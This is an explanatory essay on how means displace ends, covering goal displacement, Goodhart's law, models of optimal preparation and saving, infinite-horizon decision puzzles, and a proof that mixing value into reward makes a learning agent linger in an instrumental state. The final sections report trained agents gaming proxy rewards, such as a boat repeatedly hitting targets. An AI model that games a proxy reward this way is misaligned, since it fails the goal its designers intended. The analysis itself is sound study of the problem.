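# Over-investment in instrumental activity: how the means to a goal displace the goal

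## What it means for the means to displace the end

An agent over-invests in instrumental activity when it puts so much into the means to a goal that it achieves less of the goal. The agent can be a person, an organisation or an artificial system, and the means can be skills, tools, money, plans, allies or knowledge. Sociologists study a closely related process called *goal displacement*, in which a means takes the place of the end it once served. An agent with a distant goal will usually do badly if it never builds up any means to it, so preparation is not itself the fault. It is harder to say when preparation has gone on too long, and to explain why an agent would let that happen.

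A student has an exam in six weeks. She chooses a note-taking app, designs a system of tags and links, moves two years of lecture notes into it and then redesigns the tags. Her notes improve every week, but she hardly studies. Her *final goal* (often called a "terminal goal" or "intrinsic goal"), meaning what she wants for its own sake, is to know the subject well enough to pass. Good notes are an *instrumental goal*, which she wants only because it helps her reach the final one. The hours she works on tags are *instrumental activity*, which is any time or resources used to acquire or improve means rather than to pursue the final goal directly. *Over-investment* is instrumental activity beyond the point where more of it lowers the expected achievement of the final goal.

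These labels depend on where one stops asking "what for?". The student presumably wants to pass to get a degree, and wants the degree for some further reason. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay on goals and decision-making, gives the example of someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime, and who may take a moment to notice that she wants less crime for the sake of human lives and happiness. For most purposes it is enough to pick an end and hold it fixed.

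An instrumental goal is distinctive because it depends on a belief about what it will achieve. In the essay's example, a man wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he came to expect that the drug would kill her, he would try just as hard to keep it from her, though his wish to save her life would not have changed.

### When preparation is too much

An agent over-invests in the means to a goal when it could expect to achieve more of the goal by spending its next hour on the goal itself instead of on the means.

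Some invented numbers show how the test works. Suppose the student has 40 hours in all and spends p of them on her notes. Each hour on the notes makes her later study faster by a twentieth of its original speed. The amount she learns, counted in hours of study without any system, is then

(40 − p) × (1 + p/20).

She learns 40 units with no preparation and 45, the maximum, with 10 hours on the notes. With 20 hours she learns 40 again, and with 30 she learns 25.

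At 15 hours she has over-invested, even though she still learns more than she would have with no notes at all (43.75 units against 40) and can truthfully say that the system helped her. Whether the preparation helped is a different question from whether the last hour of it was worth spending, and people who defend their preparations tend to answer the first, which is easier. The thirtieth hour spent on the notes adds as much to her speed as the first did, but further hours eventually reduce how much she learns because they leave less time to use that speed.

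Means often work only as a whole. Someone who has taken nine-tenths of the lessons needed for a driving licence still cannot drive to work, so the test must be applied to the whole course of lessons and not to a single hour. The word "expected" in the test also matters. A household that saves against a flood has not over-invested merely because the flood never came, since the comparison depends on what the household could have known when it chose. The end must also stay the same throughout. If the student discovers that she loves designing information systems, her hours on the tags may serve that new goal well, even though they leave her unprepared for the examination.

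### Why the excess is hard to see

To an observer, the tenth and eleventh hours of note-taking in the example look the same. The benefit of either shows up weeks later, in a single mark, and the student never sees the mark she would have got by dividing her time differently. Unlike a runner who starts too fast, who finds out within minutes, someone who prepares too long may never find out, because she can blame a poor result on too little preparation.

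Progress on the means is also much easier to count than progress on the end. The application shows 400 tagged notes, up from 380 yesterday, but nothing shows how much thermodynamics the student now understands. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee et al., 2003) studied an artificial version of this situation. It defines a medium as a token, such as points or money, that people receive as the immediate reward for effort and can trade for something they want. Its experiments showed that adding a medium can change which option people choose, even though the medium has no value in itself. One of its explanations also applies to preparation. Each further hour of effort often brings less of the outcome, but the points keep arriving at a steady rate, so an agent that watches the points sees a steady return and gets no signal to stop.

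### Three routes to the same behaviour

An agent can prepare too much through miscalculation, substitution or a change in what it values. The time spent may look the same in each case, but the remedies differ.

In *miscalculation* the agent still wants the end but misjudges how much preparation it requires. The student sincerely believes that tagging her notes well will raise her grade. Planning shortcuts make such errors likely. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* treats instrumental value as an aid to efficient planning. Once a planner notices that B usually leads to C, she can aim at B without working out the whole chain each time. That stored judgement fails when B does not lead to C. The essay gives the example of a driver who needs to get into his car but would not rip the door off with a steam shovel to do so. Tidy notes have helped the student in the past, and she has not reconsidered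 whether they will help her now.

In *substitution*, the agent follows a measure of the means. The student judges an hour of tagging by whether it raises her number of notes rather than whether it helps her pass. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), an article from the British higher education think tank HEPI, describes academics who manage their publication portfolios, fit their research topics to what they think journals expect and tune their teaching indicators, under promotion systems that favour what managers can count. According to the article, some of this behaviour is defensive, by people trying to survive. An academic who needs publications to keep her post may not be mistaken about her own goals, even though the university's goal suffers. Whether anyone has over-invested therefore depends on whose goal one applies the test to.

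In *value change*, the agent comes to want the means for itself. Philosophers of AI have called the change from an instrumental goal to a final one *intrinsification*. The classic description of it in organisations is Robert Merton's account of bureaucracy, in which officials come to keep the rules for the rules' sake. The student's evenings with her tags are excessive only by the goal she began with, since they are well spent by her new values.

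An agent's choices will rarely reveal which of these routes it took. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An AI assistant that learns her tastes from her choices should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second, but her choice is consistent with both. A change in circumstances would distinguish the two explanations. In the essay on terminal values, a man pockets his car keys to drive to the supermarket for chocolate, and takes them out again when he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, which shows that he never wanted the keys for themselves.

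The same approach gives three interventions for the student, and each route predicts a different pattern of responses.

| Route | She learns how little more tagging adds | The application stops showing a count | The university cancels the examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalculation | She turns to studying | She carries on tagging | She stops |
| Substitution | She carries on | She loses interest or finds another count | She carries on while there is a count |
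| Value change | She carries on | She carries on | She carries on |

Real cases will be messier than the table, and the routes can mix. For example, a rising count can cause the student to overrate her tags, in which case hiding the count would correct a miscalculation. Habit can also keep someone at a task for a while after its purpose has gone, which looks like value change until the habit fades. The table's last column is weak evidence for means that serve many ends. A man who keeps saving after he gives up the idea of buying a house need not value money for its own sake, since he can expect to want it for something else. (The thesis of *instrumental convergence*, that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, rests on the existence of such all-purpose means.) The student's tags are a clearer case because they are useful for little besides the examination.

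Asking people directly is of limited help. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* argues that human minds do not clearly separate ends from means, that wanting to ban guns and wanting to save lives feel like the same sort of conviction, and that people probably do not keep a record of how they came to value a thing. The essay suggests asking hypothetical questions of the form "would you still do X if Y?", which amounts to working through the columns of the table in imagination, but warns that misleading dilemmas can distort the answers. It cites no experiments to support this view of human psychology.

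### Goodhart's law

Substitution is a case of a more general problem with measures, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) explains the name's origin. In 1970, as an adviser at the Bank of England, Goodhart worked on estimates of the demand for money in Britain, or how much money people and firms hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used this as one argument for ending its direct controls on bank lending, reasoning that it could restrain the growth of money through interest rates alone. The new policy appeared in 1971.

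Over the next two years broad money, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied. Narrow money, a smaller total on which the Bank relied less, kept to its old relationship. Goodhart saw much the same in most developed countries, where the measure that broke down most was almost always the central bank's preferred indicator. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, he turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the usual wording, that a pattern observed in statistics "will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it in order to control something. Goodhart's own 1997 version is stronger, because it omits "tend to" and states that a regularity "will collapse" when a government tries to rely on it for control.

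The episode was more complicated than the law suggests. Critics at the time blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart attributes a large part of the breakdown to banks' new freedom to compete for deposits. They competed so keenly that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Such a deposit adds to broad money but is no guide to spending. On his account, a policy that relied on the regularity also removed the conditions that had produced it.

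Goodhart's law lost its link to central banking in the 1990s. Hoskin's *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996) worded it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The version most people now quote comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on audit in British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was discussing examination performance at that point, according to FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law*. The more everyone expects students to reach a certain class of degree, the less anyone can learn from that class about a particular student.

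Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the term is now used so widely that it has become ambiguous. Under their narrower definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the goal. They distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms. Agents pursue both means and proxies because they are associated with the end, but a means helps to cause the end, whereas a proxy need only correlate with it.

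The number of notes the student has written, 400, is a proxy for her progress. If she starts splitting long notes in two to raise the number, it stops tracking her progress, which is an example of Goodhart's law. In the worked example above, however, each hour spent on the notes kept improving her speed at the same rate, and she still ended with less than she could have had. An agent can therefore over-invest in a means that remains as effective as it ever was, and a better measure of the means would not prevent this.

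### Reward, value and policy

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, has exact terms for much of this. The *reward function* gives the learning agent a number for each state it is in or action it takes. The *value function* gives the total future reward the agent can expect from a state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes reward as an immediate measure of performance and value as a long-run measure, and adds that many learning algorithms centre on estimating values accurately. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

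Suppose that for the man with the car keys, eating the chocolate has a reward of 10 and everything else, including holding the keys, has a reward of 0. If he thinks there is a nine-in-ten chance that the supermarket has chocolate, then standing in the hall with the keys in his hand has a reward of 0 and a value of 9. The news on the radio cuts that value to 0, if we ignore the chocolate pizza he orders instead, but it doesn't change the reward function. Final goals thus correspond to reward, while the worth of an instrumental goal appears only in value.

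Value also depends on what the agent does next. Marklund and colleagues calculate it assuming that the agent acts optimally from the given state onward, which makes the keys worth 9 to anyone who holds them while there is chocolate to fetch. If the agent stays in the hall and polishes them, they are worth 0. Similarly, the student's notes would be worth a good deal to someone who went on to study from them, but they are worth little to her if she only redesigns the tags.

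## Models of how much preparation is optimal, and of preparation that never ends

How long the student should have worked on her notes depended on how much they sped up her studying and how many hours she had, both of which were invented. A saying about an axe describes the same choice, and a simple model of it shows how the best amount of preparation changes with such facts. In the usual wording, Abraham Lincoln has six hours to chop down a tree and spends the first four sharpening the axe. He probably never said it. Barry Popik's *If I had six hours to chop down a tree*, a history of the saying, cites a printed attribution to Lincoln from 1960 and none from before the 1950s. O'Toole (2023), in *Quote*, a message to a mailing list on American dialect, passes on a version from a January 1945 Missouri newspaper in which the speaker is an unnamed wood cutter.

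Motivational speakers use the saying to argue for preparation, and it also comes up when members of effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing good efficiently, debate how much to invest in the movement's own growth. Goncharoff (2014), in *Quote*, found an older warning against endless preparation in a 1909 report of New York's health department, which advises readers to whet a blunt edge but adds, "do not always be sharpening the axe and never using it".

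### The axe with a known deadline

Suppose a woodcutter has T hours. Her capacity, meaning the wood she can cut per hour, starts at 1 and grows at a constant proportional rate r for as long as she sharpens. If she sharpens for s hours and chops for the rest, she cuts

e^(rs) × (T − s)

units of wood, where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The first factor is her capacity when she starts to chop and the second is the time she has left to use it. With T = 6 and r = 0.5, her capacity grows by about 65% in each hour of sharpening.

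| Hours of sharpening | Capacity | Hours left | Wood cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 13.4 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 2 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 1 | 12.2 |
| 5.5 | 15.6 | 0.5 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 20.1 | 0 | 0 |

Four hours is best, as in the saying, but only because a growth rate of 0.5 makes it so. To see why, consider one extra minute of sharpening. It raises her capacity by a small percentage for all the time that remains, and it costs her a minute of chopping. The gain and the loss balance when r × (T − s) = 1, so the best s is T − 1/r. At r = 0.5 she should therefore stop sharpening when two hours remain, however long she had at the outset. With 60 hours she should sharpen for 58, and with two hours or less she should start chopping at once. (A version of the saying that Popik dates to 1983 has eight hours and six of sharpening, which also leaves two.)

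In this model, she loses more by sharpening too long than by sharpening too little. An hour too much loses her 18% of the best result, and an hour too little loses 9%. Two hours too much loses her everything, while two hours too little loses 26%. If she is unsure where the optimum lies, she does better to err toward sharpening too little.

She can also be wrong about r. Suppose she believes it is 0.5, but her whetstone is poor and the true rate is 0.25. She sharpens for four hours and cuts 5.4 units, less than the 6.0 she would have cut with the blunt axe. The best choice was to sharpen for two hours, which would have let her cut 6.6 units. An honest mistake about how well a means works can therefore make preparing worse than not preparing, even when the preparation does improve the tool.

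Constant proportional growth is a strong assumption, because it means an hour of sharpening adds more to a sharp axe than to a blunt one. Suppose instead that each hour adds the same amount, so capacity is 1 + s and each hour brings a smaller percentage gain than the one before. The woodcutter now cuts (1 + s) × (6 − s) units, which reaches its maximum of 12.25 when she sharpens for 2.5 hours. Sharpening for four hours would give her 10 units, and five hours would give her 6, the same as no sharpening.

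The student's notes also worked this way. If each hour of preparation adds a fraction a of the original capacity, the best amount of preparation is half of (T − 1/a). For her this gives the same 10 hours as before, but with only 20 hours in all she should have done no work on her notes. Under either kind of growth, an agent should start on the goal at once if the initial rate of improvement multiplied by the hours available is 1 or less. A woodcutter with six hours should therefore start cutting at once if the initial gain from preparation is no more than a sixth per hour.

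When an agent has plenty of time, the optimal amount of preparation differs greatly between the two assumptions. With 60 hours, the woodcutter should sharpen for 58 if her gains compound, but for only 29.5 if they add up, in which case she should never spend more than half her time sharpening. Anyone who defends a very long preparation is therefore relying on the claim that the gains compound. That is plausible for money at interest and for some skills that make other skills easier to learn, but not for an axe, which cannot get much sharper once it is sharp.

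### Saving too much

Economists have studied the same problem for a whole country. In 1961 Edmund Phelps described a "golden rule" of saving, under which each generation saves the share of its income that it would have wanted earlier generations to save. Saving pays for capital, such as machines and buildings, and in this model capital is a means to consumption. A country has to save some of its income or it will eventually have no capital to produce with, but if it saves everything it will have nothing to consume.

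The answer in between takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose capital earns one third of national income, so that with a fixed workforce output is proportional to the cube root of capital, K. A constant fraction d of the capital wears out each year. If the country saves a share s of its output, capital settles at the level where new saving just replaces what wears out:

s × K^(1/3) = d × K.

Solving this for output, K^(1/3), gives the square root of s/d. People consume a share 1 − s of output, so long-run consumption is proportional to (1 − s) × √s. Consumption is highest when s is one third, the same as capital's share of income.

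A country that saves half its output ends up producing about 22% more than one that saves a third, and consuming about 8% less. It looks more successful by the usual measures of economic strength because it has more factories and a larger national product, but its people live worse because so much of that product goes into maintaining the factories.

Saving too much is a clearer mistake here than saving too little. If the country that saves half cuts back to a third, its consumption jumps by a third, then declines as the capital stock shrinks, and settles about 9% above where it began. People consume more in every year than they would have otherwise. A country that saves only a fifth could raise its long-run consumption by nearly 8% if it saved a third, but it would first have to consume a sixth less, and some of those who made the sacrifice might not live to see the benefit. Whether it should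 do so depends on how much people care about later generations.

Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that an economy can save too much, exceeding the golden-rule level, even when each generation saves sensibly for its own old age. People save this much because they want an income in retirement and have no better way to get one.

We can use models like Phelps's and the woodcutter's to prove that a best amount of preparation exists and to identify how it depends on the time available, the rate at which the means improves, and whether the gains compound. We cannot use them to show that real agents miss the optimum, or that they usually do so by preparing too much, since a woodcutter who follows the formula never over-sharpens. Evidence that people or machines over-prepare has to come from observing them and independently estimating what their last hour of preparation was worth.

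### When to stop thinking

Thinking about what to do is also preparation, since it takes time and helps only through the action that follows. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a stopping rule for artificial agents that treats each step of computation as an action in itself. The agent should stop thinking and act when the improvement it expects in its choice is worth less than the time further thought would take.

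Suppose the woodcutter can go to a familiar grove that will yield 10 units of wood or to an unfamiliar one that is equally likely to yield 6 or 12. Without further calculation, she should pick the familiar grove, since the other yields only 9 on average. If she first works out the unfamiliar grove's yield from her map and records, she can go there when it is 12 and to the familiar grove when it is 6, for an average of 11. The calculation is therefore worth 1 unit, and she should skip it if it would take longer than cutting that unit. If the unfamiliar grove could yield only 6 or 9, the calculation would be worth nothing, however uncertain or curious she was about the yield, because she would choose the familiar grove either way.

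Applying the rule leads to a regress, because working out whether to think further also takes time. Russell and Wefald avoided this by using quick estimates and considering one further step of computation at a time, as though the agent would act immediately afterwards. An agent that estimates in this way can stop too soon. If one step of thought cannot change its choice but two steps together could, it will judge the first step worthless and stop. The learner driver nine-tenths of the way to a licence would make the same mistake by judging each lesson separately. An agent that overrates how much thinking will help thinks for too long, as some researchers suspect language models do when they reason at length about easy questions.

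### When nobody knows the deadline

So far, the woodcutter has known exactly when her time would run out. Suppose instead that the owner may come back for the axe at any moment, with a constant chance per hour, or *hazard rate*, of h. If h is one sixth, she still has six hours on average.

The chance that she still has the axe after s hours of sharpening is e^(−hs). If she does have it, she can cut e^(rs) units an hour, and she can expect to keep it for a further 1/h hours. Her expected output is the product of the three:

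e^(−hs) × e^(rs) × 1/h = e^((r − h)s)/h.

If r is smaller than h, every hour of sharpening lowers her expected output, and she should chop at once. If r is larger than h, every hour raises it. With r = 0.5, her expected output is 6 units if she starts immediately, 22.8 if she sharpens for four hours, 328 if she sharpens for twelve and about 17,900 if she sharpens for a full day. No amount of sharpening is best, because sharpening longer always raises her expected output, so if she continues until it stops being worthwhile, she never cuts any wood.

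These large expected values come from increasingly rare successes. She has a 51% chance of keeping the axe long enough to chop if she sharpens for four hours, 14% if she sharpens for twelve and under 2% if she sharpens for a day. Almost every woodcutter who sharpened for a day would end with nothing, and the average would come from the very few who kept the axe and had become enormously productive.

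Her position also never changes in a way that would make her stop. After ten hours she can still expect six more, just as she could at the start, so she faces the same choice between chopping now and waiting another hour, only with bigger numbers. Any argument that justified waiting the first hour also justifies waiting the next. She has not misjudged the whetstone or mistaken sharpness for wood, and she still wants only wood. Unlike the three routes to over-investment described earlier, this one requires no error or change in the agent.

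The endless wait requires growth that outpaces the hazard forever. In general, an agent that faces a constant hazard h should prepare for as long as its capacity grows proportionally faster than h. If the woodcutter's capacity is 1 + s after s hours of sharpening, its proportional growth falls as she sharpens and reaches the hazard rate of one sixth after five hours. She should start chopping then, with an expected output of 15.6 units. No axe, skill or company can grow at a fixed percentage indefinitely, so the endless wait is an idealisation. But a long spell of fast growth is realistic enough, and an agent in the middle of one faces the same comparison every day.

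### Rewards that are always better later

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock posed a version of the problem that involves no risk, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). A bottle of fine wine normally improves for some years and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving for ever. When should its owner drink it? A mortal owner can drink it towards the end of her life. An immortal owner has no best day to drink it, because waiting one more day would always be better, yet if she always waits she never tastes it.

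*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a version in which waiting is painful. A man in Purgatory is offered a day in Hell followed by two days in Heaven, after which he will return to Purgatory for good. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. At the end of the day in Hell, God offers him another day there for two more days in Heaven, and he accepts for the same reason. After ten deals he has earned twenty days in Heaven for ten in Hell. But he accepts every new offer, so he stays in Hell forever and never reaches Heaven.

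*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives a similar example with a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step but needs a fixed amount of upkeep. An agent that believes it has an infinite horizon always maintains the reservoir and never taps it. Even if the agent risked not surviving each step, it would still prefer to wait if it maximised expected utility and its chance of surviving each step was better than one in two, ignoring upkeep.

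Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* approaches the problem through the theory of AI. It defines AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run, which chooses its actions to maximise total expected reward across every environment a program could generate, giving simpler environments more weight. The definition leaves open how far ahead the agent should look. A passage headed "Immortal agents are lazy" explains what can go wrong if it looks infinitely far.

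In Hutter's example, an agent earns holidays by working. After k consecutive days of work it can take k² days off, so 10 days of work earn 100 days of holiday and 100 days earn 10,000. Each day of work brings a reward of 0 and each day of holiday brings 1. If the agent knows it will live for 110 days, it should work for the first 10 and rest for the other 100. Repeatedly working for two days and then resting for four would give it only about 73 days off.

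An agent with 10,100 days should work for 100 of them, or 1% of its life, compared with 9% for the agent with 110 days. As its life gets longer, an agent should spend a smaller share of it on work, but more days working at the start. An agent whose life never ends puts off its holiday indefinitely, so it works every day and its total reward is 0, which Hutter calls "obviously the worst possible behavior". The agent is lazy only in the sense that it never collects its reward. It fails this way even when it knows exactly how its environment works, so learning more about the environment would not prevent the failure.

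### The procrastination paradox

In the puzzles so far, the agent waits because it gains by waiting. An agent that trusts its future self too readily can also put off a task for ever, even when it gains almost nothing by the delay. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described this *procrastination paradox* in 2013, and Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares later analysed it in their work on self-improving agents.

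An agent has to press a button at least once, and it doesn't matter on which day. Pressing takes a little effort, so the agent presses the button today unless it can prove that a later version of itself will. Tomorrow's agent will follow the same rule, so it will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. If today's agent trusts its successor's proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, and it doesn't press it. Every later agent reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

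An agent that plans ahead has to place some trust in its future self, even though that trust is the obvious fault here. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about, discusses this under the name *Vingean reflection*. The agent plans in some detail and relies on its future self, which may be more capable, to fill in the rest.

Mathematical logic limits how an agent can justify relying on its future self. By Löb's theorem, a consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. An agent that accepts the principle for every statement can therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. According to *Embedded Agency*, agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that do so without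 a reason tend to be consistent but put tasks off for ever.

Attempts to escape the dilemma have had partial success. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a machine considering changes to its own code cannot even affirm that its existing reasoning is sound. One way out is to use the successor only to prove theorems, but then the first agent has to take every action itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for an agent that can reason about its own reasoning, and it proposes two that avoid the problem. However, a consistent agent can still wait instead of pressing the button.

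The paradox is less relevant to people, who do not usually put off writing a letter because they have a formal proof that they will write it tomorrow. But people do treat "I can do it later" as if it meant "I will do it later", and an agent that cannot tell the two apart has no reason to act on any particular day.

### Horizons and discounting

The simplest remedy is a known last day for pressing the button. If that day is Friday, the agent has to press the button on Friday if it has not done so before, so on Thursday it has good reason to rely on Friday's agent. A known lifetime also solves Hutter's holiday problem. But Hutter points out that designers usually do not know how long an agent will run, partly because people decide how long to run it based on how well it performs.

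A deadline can also come too late to help much. Suppose the axe's owner may still return for it at any moment, but the woodcutter knows that she will lose it after 60 hours at the latest. She now has a best plan, which is to sharpen for about 57.6 hours, but her chance of still having the axe by then is roughly one in 15,000.

The horizon must also be a fixed date. If the woodcutter always looks six hours ahead, her best plan at nine o'clock is to sharpen until one and then chop until three. At ten she looks ahead to four o'clock and plans to sharpen until two. She always intends to start chopping in four hours and never does. Hutter considers a horizon that grows with the agent's age, and remarks that people seldom plan further ahead than about as many years as they have already lived. Such a horizon would get his agent to take its holiday, because once it has earned more days off than its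 horizon covers, it gains nothing from another day's work. It would not help the woodcutter, because her horizon would still keep moving later.

Another common remedy is to discount the future, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. Discounting at a rate g per hour has the same effect on the woodcutter's decision as adding g to the hazard, so she stops delaying, and doesn't sharpen at all, once g exceeds r − h. For her, that threshold is one third per hour. At any higher rate, wood cut six hours from now would count for less than a seventh of wood cut immediately. As long as her capacity grows at a constant percentage, discounting can only switch her from endless preparation to none.

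Hutter objects that any discount rate introduces an arbitrary time scale. His earlier paper, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, calls exponential discounting "no real solution" for this reason. If the designer makes the discount very slight to avoid the arbitrariness, the original problem returns. Judging the agent by its average reward over an infinite future does not help either, because the agent could waste the first million days without lowering that average.

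Discounting can also cause procrastination. In *Rational procrastination*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a professor who has to make an important phone call and values present pleasure above future pleasure. The professor calculates that it is better to play a computer game now and call later, because a few more hours' delay will hardly matter. In the afternoon he makes the same calculation and reaches the same answer. Discounting gives the owner of the wine a reason to drink it sooner, but it also gives people a reason to put off unpleasant tasks. Someone whose goal itself requires unpleasant work could therefore discount the future heavily and still never begin.

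### Binding plans

An agent could instead commit in advance to stop preparing at a chosen time. Arntzenius and colleagues examine this idea with a puzzle about Eve and an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any finite number of pieces without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden of Eden, which she wants above all to avoid. Satan invites her to consider the first piece alone. If she takes only finitely many of the others, this one is a harmless extra. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she must leave anyway and might as well have it. Either way she should take it, and the same reasoning applies to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and must leave the Garden.

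If Eve can bind herself, she can resolve to take a million pieces and stop. No number is best, since one more piece would always be slightly better, but any finite number is far better than ruin. If she cannot bind herself, the resolution is useless, because after the millionth piece she has every reason to take the next. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that an Eve who is certain her present choice has no influence on her later ones is rationally required to take every piece. They attribute her ruin to her inability to bind herself, which they do not count as a failure of rationality.

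They treat a case much closer to the procrastination paradox in the same way. Fred must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and he wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, always says "0" and wins nothing. If he could have formed an intention at the outset to keep saying "1", and the intention would have made him likely to do so, he was irrational not to form it. Otherwise, he made no irrational choice.

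Other philosophers find this too lenient. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects the underlying principle that a decision rule is not at fault if the only agents it leads to disaster are those who cannot bind themselves. He argues that this principle would have surprising consequences for several other debates in decision theory. Bartha, Barker and Hájek, in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, stress how odd it is that each choice in the sequence seems better than the one before, yet the choice the sequence leads to is far worse than any of them. Someone could extract money from such an agent step by step, much as they could from a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even though the agent's preferences have no obvious defect.

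Binding also has to be very reliable in Eve's case. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with observing that if Eve has even a one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each piece, independently of the others, she is certain to give in infinitely often. A little unreliability helps the owner of the EverBetter Wine, because if she has any fixed chance of opening the bottle each year, she is certain to drink it eventually, although she cannot say when.

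Pollock himself later gave up the search for a best plan. In *Plans And Decisions*, Pollock (2005) argues that rational choice cannot aim at finding an optimal plan, however "optimal" is defined, and describes decision-making as a process with no precise target and no final step. On this view, an agent adopts a good plan and replaces it after finding a better one. The owner of the wine would not need to find the best day before opening the bottle. But if she may always revise her plan, "drink it next year instead" will always count as an improvement, so she also needs a reason to stop revising.

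Charitable foundations face a version of the woodcutter's choice, since money they invest today can pay for more good works later. In an invented example, a foundation's investments grow by 5% a year after inflation, and it has a 1% chance each year of losing the money or its purpose. By the woodcutter's formula, its expected spending doubles for every 17 years it waits, provided that a dollar does as much good later as it would now. Galle (2021), in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, argues that American law also strongly encourages charitable institutions to save, even when present needs are great, because the tax subsidies on their money become more valuable the longer it stays unspent. Charitable institutions in the United States hold over a trillion dollars.

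Some donors set a closing date to prevent this. Francie Ostrower, who studied limited-life foundations for the Urban Institute, a research organisation, quotes one such donor: "Twenty-five years after I'm gone, the foundation will terminate." Such a date forces the foundation to spend, but the donor has to choose it without knowing what the investments will earn or how great the need will be when the money runs out.

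## What goes wrong when a means is rewarded as an end

The woodcutter who sharpens her axe forever still wants only wood. Suppose instead that her employer notices that sharp axes lead to wood, and pays her a little for every hour her axe is sharp. Chopping blunts an axe, so she may now earn the most by keeping it sharp and not chopping. The employer has treated a sharp axe as a reward in its own right, when its value comes from the wood it can help produce later.

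Marklund and colleagues call this mistake *conflation* of reward and value, and they prove that a small amount of it can make an agent do as badly as possible. In their set-up, a designer does not have the agent's true reward function r and trains it on a proxy reward function instead. The proxy conflates reward and value if, after a change of scale and zero point, it equals

(1 − β) × r + β × V,

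where V is the value function of an agent that acts optimally. The number β, the *degree of conflation*, is more than 0 and at most 1. With β at 0.05, the proxy is 95% reward and 5% value. The scale and zero point do not matter, because doubling every reward or raising them all by the same amount leaves the same policy on top.

### An agent that stops one step short

The proof concerns an agent that moves between three states. In the *common state* it receives no reward, and each attempt to move to the *instrumental state* succeeds with a small probability e. In the instrumental state it receives a reward of −1 at every step, and it can stay or move on to the *terminal state*, where it receives a large reward M before returning to the common state.

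With M = 100 and e = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move on spends about 100 steps of each round trip in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. It earns 99 in about 102 steps, or 0.97 a step, and no policy does better. The worst policy is to enter the instrumental state and stay there, which earns −1 a step.

Suppose the designer knows that the instrumental state leads to the terminal state, and so gives it a proxy reward of 1. The other two rewards are correct. Under the proxy, round trips earn 101 in 102 steps, or 0.990 a step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1 a step. The agent stays, and its true loss is 1 on every step. A bonus equal to 1% of M has produced the worst possible result. The agent stays whenever the proxy reward for the instrumental state exceeds eM/(1 + e), which is about 0.99 here.

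The threshold is so low because the agent can be in the terminal state for at most one step in 102, so a reward of 100 there averages less than 1 per step. If attempts to leave the common state succeeded half the time, a round trip would take four steps, and the agent would stay in the instrumental state only if the proxy reward for it exceeded 33.

The same failure follows from the formal definition. If the common state's value is set to 0, the instrumental state's value is about 97 and the terminal state's about 99. A proxy that mixes in slightly more than 2% of value rates the instrumental state above the threshold. The first theorem of Marklund and colleagues extends this to any degree of conflation, however small. If M is large enough and e is small enough, the policy that is best by the proxy earns a true reward of −1 per step. Their proof uses generous margins, requiring M above 10,000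 for 3% conflation, although an M of 100 is enough when e is 0.01.

Two features make the example sensitive. The state with the high reward is hard to revisit, and the agent can easily remain in a state that has high value but a reward well below average. Many ordinary goals have both features. The student can sit her examination once, but she can tag her notes every evening. If something forced her to move on after each session, an inflated reward for tagging would do little harm, since she could collect it only on her way to the next stage. (Trained agents have behaved much like the one in the example, among them a simulated cyclist that rode in circles, a racing boat that kept hitting the same targets and a player of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* that stayed at the top of a ladder.)

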